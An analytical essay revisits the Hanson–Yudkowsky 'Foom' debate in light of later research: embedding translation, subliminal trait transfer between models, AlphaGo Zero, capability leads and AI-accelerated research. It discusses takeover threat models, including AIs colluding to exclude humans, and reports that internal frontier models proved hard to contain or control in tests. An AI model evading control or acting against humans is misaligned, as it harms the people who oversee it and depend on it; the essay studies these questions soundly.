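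More recent experiments test the claim about different languages directly. A text embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a passage, and two models usually give the same passage very different lists. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang, Shmatikov and colleagues (2025) built a system called vec2vec that translates between two models' embeddings by converting both into a shared intermediate form. It learns to do this without being told which embeddings represent the same passage, whereas Yudkowsky's two AIs could at least have looked at the same apple.

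Jha and colleagues tested vec2vec on 65,536 passages in batches of 8,192. In one pairing of models, the translated embedding was closest to the correct passage 99% of the time, and the correct passage's average rank was 1.19. Without translation, the correct passage's average rank was about 4,169, roughly the same as chance. The translations had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to the correct embeddings, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. An older method, optimal transport, reached 0.70 but almost never identified the correct passage. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations, which are much simpler.

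The vec2vec result suggests that separately trained models can arrange meanings in similar ways. However, the result applies to passages like those vec2vec trained on, and an embedding only summarizes one passage. Translating another model's embeddings does not give a system that model's ability to write a program or prove a theorem.

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is a stranger form of transfer. In the design that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes, experimenters tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They then train a student on those numbers, which never mention cats. The student sometimes names cats as its favorite animal, and may begin an answer with "Purrfect!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

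They did not find this transfer between models that started training from different random weights. Their theory explains why shared starting weights would help. When a student begins with the teacher's weights, learning to imitate any of the teacher's outputs tends to move it toward the teacher in other ways too. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models with different starting weights, and also between models that differed in training data, data order, size or architecture. Its experiments used base models, which have not yet been trained to be chatbots, so the two results may not conflict.

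The effect is also imprecise. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which tested 30 favorite colors, a teacher's preference for one color often made the student favor related colors as well. As its title indicates, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a low-compute method of further training that adjusts a small set of added weights. Such an effect could not support a market in skills. The experiments matter here mainly because they test how much two separately trained models have in common.

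### Who was right about sharing

In a detailed scoring of the debate posted on LessWrong in 2023, Hanson won the points on content sharing and algorithm sharing, and Yudkowsky won the point on Cyc. Each prediction was scored by whose view would have left a believer less surprised, and Hanson finished slightly ahead overall. Some commenters gave Yudkowsky the points on sharing. One argued that developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch and throw away a surprising amount of earlier work. Another thought two language models could hardly exchange anything except by training on each other's outputs. A third suggested that developers seldom combine language models because the models are trained on much the same text and learn much the same things.

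They disagree largely about what counts as trade. Yudkowsky was right that developers can't easily take a piece of knowledge out of one model and insert it into another. But a rival can download a whole model, copy a published method or train on another model's answers, and any of these can narrow a lead. The two men disagreed about whether gains stay with the project that made them, and the evidence favors Hanson, though less clearly for the best models, whose owners can refuse to share them. Davis also cautioned, in the 2022 comment, that people can easily persuade themselves afterward that their own side was less surprised.

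### Raw data, human text and AlphaGo Zero

Language models can make Hanson's "pure fantasy" remark look wrong or right. Their developers train a fairly simple mathematical design on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, without entering the rules of grammar or the facts of geography by hand. A reader of the 2008 post would not have expected this to produce a system that can converse on almost any subject.

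The text, however, is much less raw than a camera's images, because people wrote it and it contains centuries of their discoveries, explanations and arguments. Developers also select it carefully and add examples of good answers. This looks like the inheritance that Hanson told Yudkowsky an AI would need. He was right that it would matter, though he was wrong about how much work people would have to do to pass it on.

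The best case that an AI can do without knowledge gathered by others came from the board game Go. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) described a DeepMind program that learned without any human games. It became superhuman after playing against itself for three days on four of Google's specialized chips. It was also simpler than earlier versions, with one neural network instead of two. Players had built up their knowledge of Go over centuries, and the program became stronger after its designers discarded all of it. Yudkowsky concluded that architecture mattered more than Hanson had thought and that accumulated human skill mattered less.

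Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI. Hanson's main reply was that computer scientists already had many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and AlphaGo Zero added one more. Most real problems, he argued, need complicated combinations of such tools. He thought the complexity of strong, broad systems would be better evidence than the simplicity of a narrow one.

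Later systems supplied some of that evidence. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, began by imitating human games. Language models, the broadest systems, depend far more heavily on human writing. Their basic design is simple, as Yudkowsky would expect, but training fills it with billions of learned numbers, and much of that detail is content in Hanson's terms.

AlphaGo Zero is weak evidence for local growth, because Facebook reproduced its method in 2018 with ELF OpenGo, an open-source program that beat professional players. Yudkowsky had suggested that other groups might be unable to build AlphaGo Zero because they lacked Google's chips or DeepMind's expertise.

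Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that reality had turned out more extreme than his own position in the debate. He said so again in 2021, after language models had improved, and was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a general system needed and how quickly it improved with more computing power. He could now imagine AI reaching human level or beyond without recursive self-improvement, and the world staying there for a while before any Foom. That supports his view that simple designs can go far, but it weakens the link he had drawn between rapid progress and a single runaway project, because rivals can copy a simple design and buy computers too.

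## Whether one AI developer has pulled ahead of the rest

In "Wrapping Up," Hanson reduced the dispute to how much of an AI's ability comes from its architecture and how quickly people can find better architectures. He used "architecture" to mean a system's few most important and least modular features, and "content" to mean its many small modular parts. One project might get far ahead if architecture matters more than content and each big insight leads quickly to another, but nobody will if AIs improve mainly by accumulating content that developers share.

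### Twenty insights

To illustrate the second possibility, Hanson supposed there were twenty deep insights, each making a system twice as effective, which is just enough to help the project find the next one. Together, they would make the system 2^20, or about a million, times as effective. Hanson thought this was "nowhere near enough," so a Foom would need many more insights or much stronger ones.

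Hanson explained in "What Core Argument?", posted on 10 December, why he thought an AI would have to improve by more than twenty orders of magnitude to take over. He measured capability by something like economic output. With roughly ten billion people in the world, a system that could take over would need to be about ten orders of magnitude more capable than one person, and he presumed that the AI would start far below one person. He also gave his estimate as sixty doublings, which is actually about eighteen orders of magnitude. Twenty insights would supply only six orders of magnitude.

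But six orders of magnitude is also the top of the range Yudkowsky gave for how much an AI would improve between its critical point and nanotechnology. The twenty insights Hanson dismissed could therefore have been enough to reach nanotechnology by Yudkowsky's figures. Hanson was asking how much an AI must produce to outweigh everyone else, while Yudkowsky was asking how well it must think to invent a technology that would give it that advantage.

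Neither had much evidence about how many such insights there are. Yudkowsky pointed out that a human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has mostly the same design. He concluded that improvements in mind design had not reached diminishing returns by the time they produced human intelligence. He expected further gains because human thinking has so many visible flaws. For example, he thought scientists spend so much time on false leads and silly ideas that correcting this could speed up their thinking at least a thousandfold.

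Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. He agreed that evolution had probably missed substantial improvements, but he didn't see why anyone should find many of them quickly. In AI research he had mostly seen variations on "a few recycled architectural concepts."

Yudkowsky thought people should separate the question of whether compact insights exist from the question of how many people and how much time it would take to find them. The success of simple designs such as the transformer supports his view that they exist. Local growth also requires one group to find many of them before anyone else does.

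### Lumpiness

Hanson later made the same argument in terms of lumpiness. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he described Foom as the lumpiest possible case, where everything arrives at one time and place. His best measure of lumpiness was how often researchers cite each paper. The most-cited papers get a fairly small fraction of all citations, and the pattern is similar in every field. He also recalled a record of the best locomotives since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. Big ideas usually need many small ones to make them work, which smooths progress further.

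Lumpiness also affects how much warning people get. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on a single step that could come at any time, the chance of it arriving is about 0.5% every year. If it depends on thousands of small steps, it will probably arrive close to the average date, and people can track progress along the way. Hanson thought in 2019 that human-level AI was at least a century away. That now looks far too long, since AI systems already do part of their developers' research, but progress can be much faster than he expected and still come in small steps.

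In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson distinguished lumpy innovation from lumpy tasks. Eric Drexler had proposed that advanced AI could consist of many narrow services, often from separate firms. Critics such as Rohin Shah expected one broad system to do most tasks better. Hanson compared the question to a firm's choice between making something and buying it, and noted that earlier writers had greatly overestimated how large firms would become. The critics' prediction has been more accurate so far, because one model can now write programs, translate and answer medical questions. But several companies sell such a model, so a broad product need not come from a lumpy innovation.

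One large advance doesn't prove that a developer has pulled ahead, either. After AlphaGo Zero, Hanson argued in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* that one big gain should change people's estimates little, just as one big earthquake is little evidence of how often earthquakes happen. Two big gains in a row would be stronger evidence.

A more recent candidate is test-time scaling, which improves a model's answers by giving it more computing power while it works on a problem. Tillman (2026) thinks it probably caused a recent speed-up in general AI capabilities, mainly through training models to reason at length. OpenAI released its first such model, o1, in September 2024 and hid the model's full reasoning from users. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on several mathematics tests, and published its method. If test-time scaling was a lump, OpenAI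 had it to itself for about four months.

The next advance might spread more slowly. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes expects a far more powerful kind of AI to emerge suddenly and locally, and to need much less computing power. Leads among today's language models would be weak evidence about that case. Byrnes acknowledges that most AI safety researchers consider his scenario extremely unlikely or already disproved.

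Language models did not change Hanson's mind. In *AI Risk Again*, posted in March 2023, he listed what a Foom would require. One small venture would have to find one extremely potent innovation and keep everyone else from using it during the takeoff. The AI would have to surpass others in almost every important area, manage enormous internal coordination and act on its own goals. Its owners would also have to miss the danger or fail to stop it. Hanson thought this was logically possible but very far from past experience. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, an interview on Richard Hanania's podcast, he put the chance that a fast takeoff ends the world below 1%.

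Four days after the March post, Hanson added a note about the claim that models like ChatGPT could reach human performance with enough data and hardware. He wrote that this would not be sufficient for a Foom, because such a system would also need to be very good at designing and testing other AI architectures, and even then it might fail. AI systems in late 2026 are much closer to meeting that condition than when he wrote the note.

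### The leads in late 2026

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. It chooses these numbers so that σ(α(C − D)) fits the models' scores as closely as possible, where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the formula predicts a score of 50%. The single scale lets Epoch compare models that took different tests. It has no natural zero, so a score of 174 is not 3% better than 169.

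Those were the scores of the two best models in early November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Epoch reported in *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) that it had scored 174, against a previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Fable's five-point lead was equal to about four months of progress. On 17 November Epoch reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable.

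Other estimates measure how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. The lag is how long ago the closed models reached the score that the best open-weight model has now. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculates it from the testing firm Artificial Analysis's scores. Epoch's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) covers only cybersecurity.

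| Measure | Ahead | Behind | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch's index, 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | 5 points, or about 4 months |
| Epoch's index, 17 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Roughly none |
| Raschka, 3 December | Best public closed models | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | About 3 months |
| Raschka, 3 December | Best public closed models | Amazon's Ergo (US) | About 6 months |
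| Epoch on cybersecurity, 16 October | Best closed models | Best open-weight models | 6 to 7 months |

These gaps are small compared with the lead Yudkowsky expected one project to gain. Anthropic's revenue is also small as a share of the world economy, which is the measure Hanson preferred. At the third quarter's rate, it is about $68 billion a year, less than a tenth of one percent. But Yudkowsky expected an AI to take off only after it reached a critical point, so a small lead beforehand is consistent with his view. The figures are better evidence about copying, because they show that rivals can still match a new public model within months. Hanson said this was one of the things that would prevent local growth.

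### Unreleased models

One developer's lead may be much larger than public scores show. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some staff want to keep future frontier models for internal use. This would also make copying harder, because rivals can't train on the answers of a model they can't use.

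Axios also reported that the models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Hanson doubted that owners would fail to notice a dangerous AI. A commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objected that developers don't know what their models can do during training, or even for a while afterward. In this case the developers did notice, as Hanson expected, but that has not made the models easy to control.

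The best public evidence about the gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal models comes from discoveries the companies made at nearly the same time. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of three-part conditions. Trying every choice for n variables takes 2^n steps, and the hypothesis was that any method must take exponentially many. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, in which the exponent in the number of steps grows more slowly than n. According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's announcement, and so did not learn it from that announcement.

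On 5 December the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. A company that found such a weakness alone could have had a dangerous advantage. Two companies had found weaknesses, and they told the US government before issuing a joint statement. This is closer to the cooperation Hanson hoped for than to the total war he feared.

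The two cases suggest that neither company's internal models are far ahead of the other's. They are weak evidence, though, because people notice a coincidence more readily than a discovery that only one company made, and because both companies may have given their models the same famous problems. The cases also do not show that any other developer is close. OpenAI and Anthropic could remain about equal while both move further ahead of everyone else, an outcome somewhere between the two that Hanson and Yudkowsky debated.

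### AI in AI research

AI now writes most of the leading labs' code and does a growing share of their research, so a better model can speed up more of their work. This matters because Yudkowsky argued that self-improvement can sustain itself only if a group makes most of its own progress. But a company can automate most of its coding without automating most of its progress. If programming took a third of the time needed to develop a model, doing it instantly would make development only 1.5 times as fast. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run on computers that mostly belong to other companies.

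Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, provided stronger evidence that progress can come from inside a company. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he wrote that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A company can develop an algorithm without a factory and keep it secret. But Kaplan called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas.

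*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year, meaning that a given level of capability needed about a sixth as much computing as the year before. That is about 2.6 doublings a year, so twenty doublings, one for each insight in Hanson's example, would take almost eight years. The estimate combines large and small advances by many developers, whereas Hanson's example concerned one project. This progress is fast, but it is not the rapid series of private insights that a local Foom would need.

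Progress may have sped up since then. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss on its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The evaluator METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown, because each doubling of computing removes less loss than the last.

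This is the best evidence that something inside a leading company has changed. It doesn't show whether AI caused the change, and a loss that falls seven times faster doesn't mean capabilities are growing seven times faster. It also covers only OpenAI. Anthropic's best public model was still about level with OpenAI's in November, so either Anthropic made similar progress or OpenAI's gains had not yet given its public models a lead.

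If capabilities speed up in the same way, the same delay in copying will leave rivals further behind. At 14 points a year, a rival three months behind is 3.5 points behind on Epoch's index. At seven times that rate, it would be almost 25 points behind. Hanson argued that first movers gain less as growth speeds up, but he assumed that their head start would shrink along with the economy's doubling time. The head start might shrink, since rivals can also use AI to copy faster, but nobody has yet measured whether it does.

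Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will advance. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would make AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. The philosopher Toby Ord said in a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin that self-improvement probably won't cause such an explosion. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al. 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues that AI with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence. Its example is Go, where programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Any of these forecasts could be correct without one developer leaving the others behind.

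### Growth that leaves humans behind

In a comment on "Wrapping Up," Yudkowsky repeated his warning that global growth could leave people behind. He wrote that it was much easier to argue that AIs would not outpace one another than that AIs together would not outpace humans. Unless the AIs valued people, he argued, they would find it easy and profitable to agree to exclude "statue-slow, defenseless, noncontributing humans" from the system.

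Economists often argue that even a very capable trader gains by trading with a less capable one, since each can specialize. Yudkowsky answered that training a worker and checking the results take time and effort, and that this helps explain unemployment. Suppose an AI can do a task in one second but would need ten seconds to explain it to a person and check the answer. The AI would then lose time by hiring the person, even if the person worked for free.

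Hanson's reply depended more on property than on human labor. He thought AIs that traded with one another would need institutions to enforce their agreements, and that it would be "far from easy" to exterminate humans while keeping those institutions intact. He also asked why AIs that nobody had explicitly designed to be friendly must be completely selfish. Yudkowsky thought AIs could manage with fewer shared protections than people need, because an AI could watch all its investments at once and inspect its advisers' source code.

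In "Two Visions of Heritage," posted on 9 December, Hanson described how people might live without being productive. He expected future societies to keep the peace by enforcing limited property rights, such as rights to land or sunlight. The future economy would be so large that even a tiny share would be plenty for its owners. But he also wrote that nobody would enforce a system that gave most future income to a few "ancients." When Yudkowsky asked how a poor majority of AIs would replace such a legal system, Hanson said he might write a post about it. If AIs can refuse to honor large claims, Hanson needs to explain why they would keep honoring small ones.

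Some historical evidence supports each man's view. Property law has often protected people who were too old or ill to work. But European settlers upheld property law among themselves while taking land from indigenous peoples, so owners can exclude outsiders without destroying the institutions they share.

Hanson returned to the problem in *AI Risk Again*, noting that leaders of organizations already take some benefits for themselves at the expense of owners and customers. He thought people could tolerate AI-run ventures that took two or four times as much. Some ventures might suffer the equivalent of a coup, but people as a whole would do fine if each venture were only a small part of the world. His case for human safety therefore relies partly on his case against local growth.

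In Patel's discussion, Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how AIs that greatly outnumber and outthink people would treat them, and about how much to infer from the fact that current AIs mostly seem nice. The behavior of current AIs can't settle Hanson's argument about property, because these AIs don't own any and people still run the courts.
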